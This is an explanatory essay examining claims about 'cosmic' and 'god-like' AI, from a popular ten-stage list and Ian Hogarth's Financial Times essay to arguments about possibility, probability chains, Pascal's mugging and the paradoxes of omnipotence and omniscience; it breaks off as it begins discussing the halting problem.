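# Cosmic AI and God-like AI: What the Visions Claim and How They Are Judged

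## What "cosmic AI" and "god-like AI" mean

Cosmic AI and god-like AI are names for two imagined endpoints of progress in artificial intelligence. A cosmic AI would run on the matter and energy of stars, galaxies or more. A god-like AI would have knowledge or power resembling a god's. Neither exists, and nobody knows how to build one. Some people say such machines are on their way, others that they are impossible, and others that a handful of companies are racing to make one. It is often hard to tell whether people who disagree are talking about the same thing. General readers learned the terms from a list of "ten stages of AI" that circulates online and from a newspaper essay by an investor. "God-like AI" means something quite different in each.

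### The ten-stage list

In *What's next in AI (10 stages)*, an undated LinkedIn article, Igor van Gemert sorted AI into ten stages, with cosmic AI ninth and "Godlike AI" last. Future Business Tech used the same scheme in a YouTube video, *The 10 Stages of Artificial Intelligence* (28 October 2023). The video's description, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted under the same title, lists van Gemert's article and *The Singularity Is Near*, a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, as sources. Other versions followed, including one by a channel called The Paint Explainer that the project-management writer Ricardo Vargas (2025) recommended to his Instagram followers as "completely worth watching". These popular sources show how people use the two phrases, but they are not evidence about what AI can become.

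The table follows the video's order. The dates come from *The Development of AI Through The Ages*, which uses the same ten stages.

| Stage | What the popular versions claim for it | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rule-based | Follows fixed rules and cannot learn, like a thermostat | 1950s |
| 2. Context-based | Takes account of a user's history and surroundings, like Siri | 1950s |
| 3. Narrow-domain | Masters one kind of task, like the Go program AlphaGo | 1956 |
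| 4. Reasoning | Draws conclusions from complex data, like ChatGPT | 2015 |
| 5. General (AGI) | Does any intellectual task that a human can do | 2030 to 2050 |
| 6. Superintelligent | Surpasses humans in virtually every field | Late 21st century |
| 7. Self-aware | Has consciousness and a sense of itself | Late 21st or early 22nd century |
| 8. Transcendent | Creates new forms of life and merges many minds into one | 22nd century |
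| 9. Cosmic | Spreads through space and draws on the energy of stars and black holes | 22nd to 23rd century |
| 10. God-like | Knows everything, can do everything, is everywhere | 23rd to 24th century |

Claims for the ninth rung vary widely. Van Gemert describes a fairly modest cosmic AI that might explore and colonise other planets or travel to distant stars. In the transcript of a video posted by All Pro Web Designs (2023), cosmic AI sends self-replicating probes (machines that build copies of themselves) through the galaxy and perhaps uses higher dimensions to travel faster than light. The tenth rung goes further, with an AI that might work across several universes and "continually craft new universes" of its own.

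No version explains how AI would get from each stage to the next. Future Business Tech offers a real candidate mechanism for only one step: an AGI improves itself without human help until it is superintelligent, a process known as an intelligence explosion. It mentions "quantum algorithms" for self-awareness and offers nothing for the last three stages. *The Ten Stages of AI Development in Detail* (2025) lists five "potential pathways" to god-like AI, with a sentence on each. One is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. But the article also lists this loop as a route to superintelligence, self-awareness and transcendence, without explaining what else determines which of the four stages it leads to.

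The order of the stages is also inconsistent. Van Gemert puts self-aware AI just below AGI, while Future Business Tech puts it two stages above. In the 2025 article, the AI at stage eight is already "unbound by physical, biological, or computational limitations", yet the bigger AI at stage nine must still contend with the speed of light. The dates come with no reasoning, and a century between cosmic and god-like AI is meaningless without an account of what has to happen during it. Van Gemert does acknowledge that everything from the fifth stage up is "largely speculative and hypothetical".

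### Hogarth's "God-like AI"

The more influential use of the phrase is Ian Hogarth's. He wrote in the Financial Times in April 2023, in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), that a few companies were running towards a finish line without knowing what lay beyond it. Hogarth was an insider who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and co-wrote the annual State of AI report. A poster on the forum LessWrong, where a copy of the essay appeared, reported that it had been the most-read story on the newspaper's site. Hogarth wanted the companies to slow down, and Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) summarises his remedies as more research on alignment (making AI pursue what people intend), cooperation instead of competition, and some openness to government oversight.

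He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he says usually means a system "capable of generating new scientific knowledge and performing any task that humans can". He thinks the acronym fails to convey how enormous such a thing would be, so he calls it God-like AI instead. He defines this as "a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously", understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it.

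Only the word "superintelligent" separates this definition from a description of a competent adult, since people also learn on their own, understand their surroundings without a supervisor and have transformed the world around them. Superintelligence does not follow from the account of AGI that Hogarth began with, because a machine could match humans at every task without far exceeding them. He fears "a force beyond our control or understanding" but does not suggest that it would know everything. His God-like AI therefore belongs on the fifth or sixth rung of the popular list, and a reader who comes to the essay from that list will suppose that companies are racing to build an omniscient being.

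The mistake is easy to make when reading Van Gemert. His entry for the tenth rung repeats Hogarth's three clauses almost word for word, so one probably drew on the other. Van Gemert then adds omniscience, omnipotence and omnipresence without first arguing for them.

Elon Musk used the word "godlike" more carefully in an interview for God Coded, a podcast of the American magazine Tablet. IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026) dates the preview to 29 November 2026; the full episode followed on 1 December. When the host, Liel Leibovitz, asked about idolatry, Musk answered that superintelligence is "going to seem probably somewhat godlike", and so some people will worship it (Freedom Bunker, 2026). He hedged with "seem", "probably" and "somewhat", and "seem" matters most because it makes the remark a prediction about how people will perceive superintelligence.

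Others in the industry use such language to mock or accuse. The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI 'digital god'* reports Musk's claim that Larry Page once told him of hopes for a superintelligence. "Digital god" is Musk's interpretation of that private conversation. Mark Zuckerberg complained that rivals talk as if "they're creating God or something", according to The Christian Post's *What are tech moguls saying about AI, AGI and 'creating God'*.

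### AGI, superintelligence, and the difference between size and ability

Two plainer terms cover most of what Hogarth and Musk have in mind. The first, AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can do. Definitions vary. Future Business Tech requires that it can do "any software task", while Hogarth requires that it can do any task at all, which would include physical work such as plumbing. Some people think AGI already exists, and their disagreement with those who don't is partly about how to define it.

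The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition sets a minimum but no upper limit, so it covers both a machine that clearly outclasses the best human in nearly every field and one a billion times more capable than that. The more usual three-stage scale, which *From ANI to AGI and ASI* follows, runs from narrow AI to AGI and ends with superintelligence.

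Cosmic AI and god-like AI are both more extreme visions, but "cosmic" is a claim about size and resources, while "god-like" is a claim about ability. Van Gemert places one above the other, which hides this difference. Two imaginary machines illustrate it.

"Cosmic" describes an AI's size and "god-like" describes its abilities, so an AI can be one without being the other. Suppose someone turned every planet, moon and asteroid in a galaxy into unconnected pocket calculators, each adding up its own column of figures. Together they would be cosmic in size and do more sums in a second than all the computers in history. But they could not write a letter or notice that a column made no sense, and nobody would call them god-like. Now suppose an AI in one ordinary data centre does better science, plans better campaigns and argues more persuasively than all of humanity working together. Many people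 would call it god-like, even though it occupies only one building.

A larger machine can be more capable, because more matter and energy allow more computation, which a good program can use. But as with the calculators, a galaxy of hardware would not be intelligent without a suitable program and some way for its parts to work together. Even if civilisations could one day capture the light of whole stars, that would not establish what a machine running on that light could know, and a machine might outthink us without ever needing a star's worth of energy.

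Talk about size already appears in business plans. In February 2026 Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, that data centres should move into orbit because chip output is growing almost exponentially while electricity output outside China is nearly flat. He said a solar panel is about five times as effective in space as on the ground and needs no batteries there. Patel objected that energy is only 10 to 15 per cent of a data centre's cost, and that nobody can easily repair a processor in orbit. They then discussed a terawatt of data centres, a trillion watts, which is about one part in four hundred trillion of the Sun's output. The exchange is about where the power would come from, not how intelligent the machines would be.

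### Three senses of "god-like"

An example in Hogarth's essay helps clarify the word "god-like". In 2017 AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the world champion at Go. Ke said the program had still played rather like a human a year earlier, but now it was "like a god of Go". Such a remark could mean three things.

It could mean that the program is so much better than we are that we can neither match it nor follow what it is doing. This comparative sense is presumably the one Ke intended. It is slightly stricter than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, since a machine might greatly outperform humans while humans could still check its reasoning.

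It could mean that the program plays as well as the laws of physics allow any system to play, given all the matter, energy and time anyone could ever use. This is the physical-limit sense. Beating Ke Jie is not evidence that a program plays this well, because a program that surpasses the best human player could still be far below the best possible machine.

Or it could mean that the program plays perfectly, with the right answer to every possible position. That corresponds to the absolute sense, in which a god-like being is literally all-knowing or all-powerful. Go is a finite game, so perfect play exists mathematically. But the game has around 10^170 legal positions, and the observable universe holds only about 10^80 atoms, so no machine could store a table of the answers. Unless some shortcut exists, the best player that physics permits would still fall short of perfect play. Knowing everything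 about the world would require far more than perfect play in a board game with fixed rules.

The three senses need different support, so an argument that establishes the comparative sense does not establish the absolute one. Writers still switch between them. *The Ten Stages of AI Development in Detail* uses all three within two entries. It says god-like AI acts at scales "far beyond human comprehension", which is a comparative claim, since much of what humans do is also beyond a dog's comprehension. The entry one stage below includes "black hole computing", a proposal for machines near the limit of what physics permits. God-like AI is also said to have "complete knowledge of all things", which is an absolute claim. The article adds that it could design new laws of physics, which no longer fits the physical-limit sense, because that sense concerns how much a system can do under fixed laws.

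Journalists do the same thing in passing. Hogarth had warned of a machine that we might not control or understand, but had said that "we are not here yet". Noor Al-Sibai's *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God* reported that he believed machines "may soon advance to the degree of divinity". Translations of Musk's remark to Tablet also differed. The Russian daily Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026) kept his meaning, that superintelligence will so exceed human abilities that some people will credit machines with divine qualities. In Romania, Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) left out the word "seem" and any mention of how people would see the machines, and had him say that there is a chance of humans creating a superintelligence that is like a god.

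One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Hogarth's essay called the phrase "god-like AI" sensationalist and said it gave critics an easy target. Another defended it as accurate shorthand for the properties traditionally associated with gods. That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't settle what the phrase means, because people have associated very different properties with gods. Homer's Zeus is stronger than everyone else on Olympus but is still tricked by his wife, whereas the God of the medieval theologians cannot be ignorant of anything. A machine could be much more impressive than Zeus and still fall infinitely short of the theologians' God.

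## Kinds of possibility and the tests for each

The question of whether a god-like AI is possible can mean three things. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, physically possible if the laws of nature permit it, and technologically possible if some series of steps leads to it from where we are. A largest prime number is logically impossible, since Euclid proved that any finite list of primes leaves some out. Faster-than-light travel, which one of the popular videos expects of cosmic AI, involves no contradiction but conflicts with relativity as physicists understand it. A flag from Earth on a planet 30 billion light years away would break no law of nature. But planting it there is technologically impossible for us, because the universe is expanding so fast that even light leaving Earth today would never arrive.

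Something is technologically possible if there is a way to learn how to achieve it, even if we cannot do it yet. A Moon landing was therefore technologically possible in 1900. A simple nuclear-fusion reactor is beyond our present technology, as the physicist David Deutsch writes in *The Beginning of Infinity*, but physicists are confident that no law of physics forbids one, so it may already be technologically possible.

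An AI that is god-like in the physical-limit sense passes the physical test by definition, but whether any steps lead to it is an open question. An AI that is god-like in the absolute sense may be logically impossible. The comparative sense requires much less.

### What we can imagine

Philosophers often argue that something is possible because they can conceive of it. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri explain Stephen Yablo's 1993 account of conceiving in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*. On this account, someone who wants to show that a perfect being is possible has to imagine a whole world that contains one. They have to fill in enough detail, such as whether the being has ever taken human form, for the claim to be true in that world. Finding no contradiction in the sentence "there is a perfect being" is not enough.

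David Chalmers, in *Does Conceivability Entail Possibility?* (2002), distinguished what seems conceivable at first sight from what would still seem conceivable after ideal reasoning. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it. Most of us can conceive of it being true and of it being false, yet one of the two is mathematically impossible. Chalmers thinks only ideal conceivability is a safe guide to what is possible. This standard doesn't help much with god-like AI, because nobody has reasoned ideally about anything as complicated as a mind.

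Peter van Inwagen is more sceptical still. In "Modal Epistemology" (1998) he accepts that we know many everyday possibilities, for instance that a table could have stood two feet to the left. He denies that we can judge cases remote from ordinary life, and *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) lists "Anselmian beings", meaning perfect ones, among these cases. He compares this to judging distances by eye. People can see roughly how far away a tree is, but they needed astronomy to find out how far away the Sun is.

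Van Inwagen's best example is transparent iron. Suppose I imagine a Nobel laureate thanking those who supported her long search for it and holding up what looks like a chunk of glass. He says I have imagined a world, but not one in which there is transparent iron, because nothing in the scene settles what the chunk is. To do better, I would have to imagine its structure in the kind of detail that physicists use to explain superconductivity.

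Imagining a god-like AI is usually like imagining that speech. We picture a machine that answers every question while scientists look on in amazement. The scene would look the same if the machine were very good but not all-knowing, or if some of its answers were wrong and nobody present could tell. So being able to imagine the scene doesn't show that an all-knowing machine is possible.

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object that van Inwagen borrows Yablo's account, which takes "possible" to mean "true in some possible world", when it is far from obvious that any possible worlds exist. But they defend a weaker thesis that still supports his advice about method. Even if van Inwagen is wrong about why imagination fails in remote cases, relying on imagination there would be rash.

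Failing to imagine something is also weak evidence that it is impossible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses a critic, Fearon, who asks how anyone can "constructively define" a superintelligence we cannot currently conceive of. The paper replies that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This is a good answer to anyone who rules out superintelligence because it is hard to picture. But it gives no reason to expect superintelligence in particular, and Fearon can still reasonably ask for a definition.

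### What physical law permits

Calculation is a better guide to what is possible than imagination. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, calls his version of this approach exploratory engineering. Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes him describing it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law". The engineer uses well-tested laws to work out what a device of a certain design would do, without asking how to make it. Drexler takes the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky as his model. According to Fourmilab's review of Drexler, Tsiolkovsky had shown by 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit, though he had no idea how to build the engines or the guidance system.

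The physicist Freeman Dyson took a similar approach when he considered what signs of alien engineering astronomers might look for. According to *Galactic-scale macro-engineering* (2014), his rules were to think of the biggest projects that the laws of physics allow, use only technology that people already understand, and ignore the cost. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) calls this general approach arguably the best we have for judging whether an imagined technology is feasible, though he admits that it won't always give a definite answer.

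Testing possibility by calculation works better for cosmic AI than for god-like AI. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the speed a rocket gains as its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its full mass to its empty mass. Physicists have equally good equations for how much sunlight a cloud of solar collectors would catch. Nobody has an equation that predicts from a description of a machine how well it would do science.

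Exploratory engineering is also limited to the laws we know. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) suggests that when engineers struggle with a new technology, the cause may be a limit nobody has discovered yet. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) points out that no amount of evidence proves a physical theory. A design that passes every known test could therefore still be impossible.

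Hanson disagrees with Drexler about speed. He agrees that physics allows vastly better manufacturing, but finds this consistent with technology growing at its current rate for another few centuries, or at a tenth of that rate for millennia. Writing 27 years after Drexler's first book, he guessed that we had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way and had one to three centuries to go. A reader replied that machine intelligence might shorten this considerably, which may be true but is a separate claim about AI that needs its own argument.

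Deutsch goes much further than Drexler. He claims that people can achieve anything the laws of nature permit, given the right knowledge. *Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) argues for this by elimination. If nobody ever performs some task, that may be an accident, or people may lack the knowledge or wealth, but neither makes the task impossible. The only remaining explanation is an obstacle that no knowledge could overcome. But a true statement that such an obstacle exists would itself be a law of nature, so the laws would forbid the task.

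*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises the concern that this is a tautology (we can solve a problem if we know how to solve it) before concluding that Deutsch's real point is that there are no barriers to knowledge. I think the problem is what Deutsch counts as a law. He considers a machine that could keep existing if it already existed, but that nobody could build from natural resources, and he classes its task as impossible. This is consistent, but it means we can't show that a task is possible just by checking it against the speed of light and the conservation of energy. We would also have to know that the machine can be built from natural resources, which is what was in dispute.

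In his technological completion conjecture, Bostrom suggests that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively stop. "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. He says the conjecture could be false if some technology is so difficult that no amount of effort would ever produce it, or if people never develop one that they could have developed. He finds the general idea plausible because neglected technologies become easier to develop as instruments and understanding improve. He also notes that people may not use every capability they have.

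A Rubik's Cube shows how a permitted arrangement can be unreachable by a given set of moves. If you take a cube apart and put the pieces back at random, then eleven times out of twelve no sequence of turns will solve it. Every piece fits, but you can't get to that arrangement from a solved cube by turning the faces. You have to take the cube apart. Bostrom is in effect betting that a civilisation that keeps looking will find another way to reach arrangements its known methods can't.

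One reason to doubt Bostrom's conjecture is that civilisations may level off with fairly mundane technology, as *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) suggests. The paper mentions the slowing of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but a slowdown lasting a few decades is weak evidence about what people could do in a million years. A bigger worry is the "if" in the conjecture, since a civilisation that destroys itself or loses interest will not complete its technological development.

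### What already exists

The easiest way to show that something is possible is to find an example. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anybody built an aeroplane. Similarly, the human brain shows that a physical object can have human-level intelligence.

Concluding that a computer could have it too requires a further step. The usual argument is that the brain is a finite physical system that follows physical laws, and that, by a principle due to Deutsch, a universal quantum computer can simulate any such system. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) set out and reject this argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They object that the principle is a conjecture, that simulating a brain would require a description of about 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings, which nobody can obtain, and that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one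 course of events.

The point about measurement is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but engineers don't have to do that, just as aircraft designers didn't have to copy a bird feather by feather. Landgrebe and Smith also argue more generally that a system that learns from past data does well only if the future resembles the past, and that human life keeps changing in ways past data don't capture. But people learn from the past too, and they cope with the same changing world. Landgrebe and Smith accept that whatever enables people to cope is physical, so a changing world cannot by itself rule out general intelligence in a physical system. People may still never work out how to build one.

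People disagree about how general human intelligence is. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) reports that Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, think the brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper answers that people have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Whoever is right about the word "general", human brains are an existence proof only for intelligence with limited memory, since no brain has ever had unlimited memory.

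The human brain also gives us little evidence about how far intelligence can exceed its own level. Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to a limit, or that any limit lies far beyond it. There is some other evidence for the comparative sense. AlphaGo showed that a machine can outclass everyone at one game, and a large research institute can solve problems that would defeat any of its members alone. Neither shows that one machine could far surpass humans in every field. Arguments for that conclusion, such as Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion, need premises that we can't get from the brain.

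The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but we know of nothing that does the same for the more extreme endpoints. Nobody has seen a computer the size of a star, and the physicist Frank Tipler's theory of endless computation concerns a far future that nobody has observed. Some people would offer God as proof that omniscience is possible, but even if God exists, that would not show that anyone could build a machine with the same knowledge, because theologians hold that nobody made him.

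### From possible to probable

Many possible things are very unlikely. A common way to estimate how likely an endpoint is is to list the steps that lead to it and multiply their probabilities. If there are five steps and each has a probability of 0.8, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the whole sequence will probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed.

The usual reply is that the steps are correlated. Multiplying the probabilities does not require the steps to be independent, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes of a similar calculation, but each figure must be the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If 0.8 is instead the probability of each step on its own, the chance of all five could be anything from zero to 0.8.

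For example, suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that intelligence is a fairly tractable engineering problem and each step has a 0.95 probability of success. Otherwise, it is a very hard problem and each step has a 0.35 probability. Averaged over the two cases, each step still has a probability of 0.8. But the chance that all five succeed is now about 0.58, because success at the first step is evidence that the problem is tractable and that the other steps will succeed.

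A longer list of steps also tends to give a lower answer. Ten steps at 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. Splitting one step into four shouldn't change the result, because the probabilities of the four parts should multiply back to the original figure. But people are reluctant to write down 0.99, so a sceptic can reach almost any low number by adding steps.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the most careful attempt of this kind in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They asked whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They listed ten conditions, including suitable algorithms, cheap robots and no derailment by war, and gave them probabilities from 16 to 95 per cent. The product was 0.4 per cent. They admitted that any such framework is "almost fated to produce low odds". They said theirs would be unfair if it overlooked other routes,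 or if the probability of each condition didn't assume that the earlier ones had been met, but they believed they had avoided both mistakes.

Other routes can raise the overall probability considerably. If two independent routes each have a 0.33 chance, the chance that at least one works is about 0.55. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to allow for this by keeping their conditions generic, but some of the conditions come from their demanding definition. An AI that did brilliant science at enormous cost would fail their test but might still be god-like in the comparative sense. Their 0.4 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance of superintelligence.

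People who expect the worst from AI also rely on chains of claims. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* into four claims that must all be true. The first, that current techniques can reach superintelligence, itself requires both that capability keeps growing with computing power and data and that no barrier gets in the way. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of these claims has to answer the same questions about whether the claims are correlated and whether other routes lead to the same outcome.

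The whole chain cannot be more probable than its least probable step, however the steps are related. A machine that knows everything would have to be a superintelligence, so it cannot be more likely than superintelligence. If omniscience turns out to be contradictory, the probability of such a machine is zero, even if the other steps are likely.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Some people think a low probability hardly matters when the stakes are large enough. If the future could contain whole galaxies of happy people, acting on a one-in-a-trillion chance of bringing it about may seem more important than anything else we could do. This reasoning uses expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short dialogue, shows how strange the results can be.

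A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a reward in return. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will also keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life. By Pascal's own estimate, the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, and he would give up only one. He can find no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

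The dialogue grew out of a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also named the problem. In his version, the mugger threatens to harm a vast number of people. A firm policy of ignoring blackmail handles that threat. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* observes that the policy doesn't help against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward. Pascal also can't blame the paradoxes of infinity, because every number in the story is finite.

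In *Counting on numbers*, Baumann (2009) answers that Pascal should believe the mugger less as the promised reward grows. Bostrom's Pascal does reason like this early on. He gives the mugger perhaps one chance in a thousand of paying back 100 livres, and a much lower chance of paying back 20,000. This is sensible, because a liar can promise a large sum as easily as a small one. But to justify refusing the mugger, Pascal's confidence has to fall at least tenfold every time the promise grows tenfold, and it isn't obvious why it should.

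Hanson suggested a reason, now known as the leverage penalty. If a world contains a vast number of people, very few of them can decide what happens to all the rest, so I am correspondingly unlikely to be one of those few. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could lead us to dismiss such a claim even when it was probable enough to take seriously.

Pascal could also reject the assumption, which he grants the mugger, that value has no upper limit. If it has one, the mugger can't keep raising the value of his offer indefinitely. But near the limit, saving another billion lives would count for almost nothing. Or Pascal could ignore all probabilities below some threshold, though he might then ignore each of a million small dangers that together were very likely to kill him. He could also reason that some other being might equally reward him for keeping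 his wallet, so the two possibilities roughly cancel. In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend advises him to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value, and they consider how far this would protect him from future muggers.

None of these replies has won general agreement, and the problem doesn't depend on magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a quiet pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. The stranger's argument relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

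People who work on unlikely but enormous risks often compare this work to voting, as EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* does. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, yet few people think voters are being mugged. But we can estimate a voter's chance from polls, the size of the electorate and past results. Pascal, in the thought experiment, had no such evidence and gave a figure only because the mugger kept asking for one. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of an all-powerful machine at one in a trillion has usually picked the number because they didn't want to say zero, which makes it too arbitrary to multiply by a galaxy's population in an expected-value calculation.

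## Could a machine know everything or do anything?

Theologians and their critics have argued for centuries about whether a being could know everything or do anything, and most of their arguments apply equally to a machine. Mathematicians and physicists have since added results about computers and forecasts.

### Omnipotence and the stone

Philosophers have meant at least two things by omnipotence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence*. Descartes seems to have meant the power to bring about anything whatsoever. Aquinas and Maimonides thought this made no sense. If someone had the power to make a shapeless cube, then a shapeless cube could exist, which is impossible. On a more modest definition, a being is omnipotent if it has maximal power, meaning that no being could be more powerful overall.

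The best-known puzzle about omnipotence is the paradox of the stone. Can an omnipotent being make a stone so heavy that she cannot move it? If she can, there could be a stone she cannot move, and if she can't, there is a stone she cannot make. Either way, there seems to be something she cannot do.

The usual reply follows Aquinas in holding that omnipotence covers only what is logically possible. George Mavrodes applied this to the stone in 1963, and Yujin Nagasawa's *A New Defence of Anselmian Theism* describes the move as limiting the scope of our ordinary definition. If the being is omnipotent by nature, then "a stone that she cannot move" is as contradictory as a shapeless cube, and failing to make one is no weakness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that making a stone too heavy for its maker to lift is a possible task, since anyone with enough concrete can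 do it. But the builder makes a block that a builder cannot lift, while an omnipotent being would have to make a block that an omnipotent being cannot lift, which is impossible.

This reply does not work for a machine, because no machine would be omnipotent by nature. Its engineers could have wired it wrongly, and it could presumably break down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers another solution for a being that merely happens to be omnipotent. The being makes the stone, moves it, and then gives up its omnipotence, after which it cannot move the stone. An AI could do the same by deleting part of itself, so the paradox does not show that an omnipotent machine is impossible.

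Physics is a bigger obstacle. Aquinas's God can do anything that involves no contradiction, which includes sending a message faster than light and creating energy from nothing. A machine works by moving matter and energy around, so it can do neither if relativity and the conservation of energy hold. Omnipotence in Aquinas's sense would then be physically impossible for a machine, even if it is logically possible. Some popular accounts of god-like AI expect it to design new laws of physics, but any law a machine could suspend by rearranging matter would be only a local regularity. Deeper laws would allow the change and still limit what else the machine could do.

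Even a being not bound by physics would have some limits. It could not now make a raindrop fall yesterday, or make Parmenides lecture for the first time when he has already lectured. It would also have to be the only omnipotent being, if a thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is right. Suppose that one omnipotent being tries to move a feather while another tries to keep it still. If their efforts cancel out, neither can control even a feather, so neither is omnipotent. The philosopher Richard Swinburne nevertheless thinks that several omnipotent beings could coexist, and one defence of this view is that all-knowing and morally perfect beings would never disagree. But whether a feather moves is usually of no moral importance, so even perfect beings could try to do opposite things. If several companies were racing to build an omnipotent AI, therefore, at most one could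 succeed. Two AIs that were god-like only in the comparative sense could both exist, though they might obstruct each other for a long time.

### Is there such a thing as all the truths?

An omniscient being knows every truth and believes nothing false. In 1988 the philosopher Patrick Grim argued that there can be no such being, because there is no set of all truths for it to know. He restated the argument at the start of an exchange of letters with Alvin Plantinga, a defender of theism, which they published as Plantinga and Grim (1993), in *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*. It goes like this:

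1. Suppose there is a set, T, that contains every truth.
2. T has many subsets. A set of just three truths already has eight subsets, if we count the empty one and the whole set.
3. For each subset of T there is a separate truth about it, for instance that "grass is green" belongs to it, or that it doesn't. So there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of T.
4. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members, even if it is infinite.
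5. So there are more truths than T has members, and T does not contain every truth after all.

The argument relies on Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members. For infinite sets, "more" means that any attempt to pair members with subsets leaves some subset without a partner. Suppose we could pair each truth in T, the set of all truths, with a subset of T so that every subset had a partner. Let D be the set of truths that don't belong to the subset they are paired with. D is a subset of T, so some truth must be its partner. If that truth is in D, then it belongs to its own subset, so it should not be in D. If it is not in D, then it doesn't belong to its own subset, so it should be in D. Both cases are contradictory, so D has no partner and the pairing fails. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument.

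Plantinga accepted that there is probably no set of all truths but denied that omniscience needs one. We can say that every proposition is either true or not true without gathering the propositions into a set. *Truth without truths* (Catterson, 2023) points out that mathematicians do something similar when they prove theorems about every set, although standard set theory has no set of all sets. An omniscient being could likewise know every truth without there being a set of all truths.

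Grim answered with a version that uses properties instead of sets. Suppose some property belongs to all truths and to nothing else. By the same diagonal reasoning, there are more properties that apply to some of those truths than there are truths with the original property. Each of these properties gives us a further truth, so the original property has missed some. Plantinga replied that we should reject the assumption that the diagonal property, the counterpart of D, always exists. Grim thought this arbitrary, since nobody has a general rule for which diagonal properties to reject, and mathematicians who rejected all diagonals would lose Gödel's theorems and the usual construction of the real numbers. Plantinga said that he did have a principle, which was to give up the least plausible claim when plausible claims lead to a contradiction.

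Plantinga also accused Grim of refuting himself. Grim had to conclude that no proposition is about all propositions, but that conclusion is itself about all propositions. Grim hoped to escape by putting phrases like "all propositions" in scare quotes. Plantinga asked what the sentence would mean without the quotation marks. If it expresses a proposition, the problem returns, and if it expresses none, Grim has not told us what to believe. Lembke (2012) thinks Plantinga won decisively.

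Catterson instead suggests that truth is more like water than like a crowd of people. We can divide a cup of water into two half cups or four quarter cups, and each is still water, so the question "How many waters are there?" has no answer. If truths don't come in countable units either, the collection of all truths has no definite size and Cantor's theorem does not apply to it.

Plantinga's charge that Grim's argument refutes itself is hard to answer, but Plantinga has no general way to tell good diagonal properties from bad ones, and he conceded that giving one up has a drawback. Both men agreed that the problem isn't unique to theology. If Grim is right, we can't even state that everything is identical to itself. Because his argument threatens so much of ordinary logic, it is a poor reason to doubt omniscience in particular.

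A machine with a finite memory cannot store every truth, because there are infinitely many about addition alone. But we say that someone knows how to add if they can work out any sum we give them. A fairer test of an all-knowing machine is therefore whether it could correctly answer any question that anyone asked. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can pass this test, even if we ask only yes-or-no questions about computer programs.

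### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that prints the numbers from one to ten, and others run for ever, such as one that keeps adding one. A much harder case is a program that checks the even numbers above two in order and stops only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone who could tell whether it stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove for nearly three centuries.

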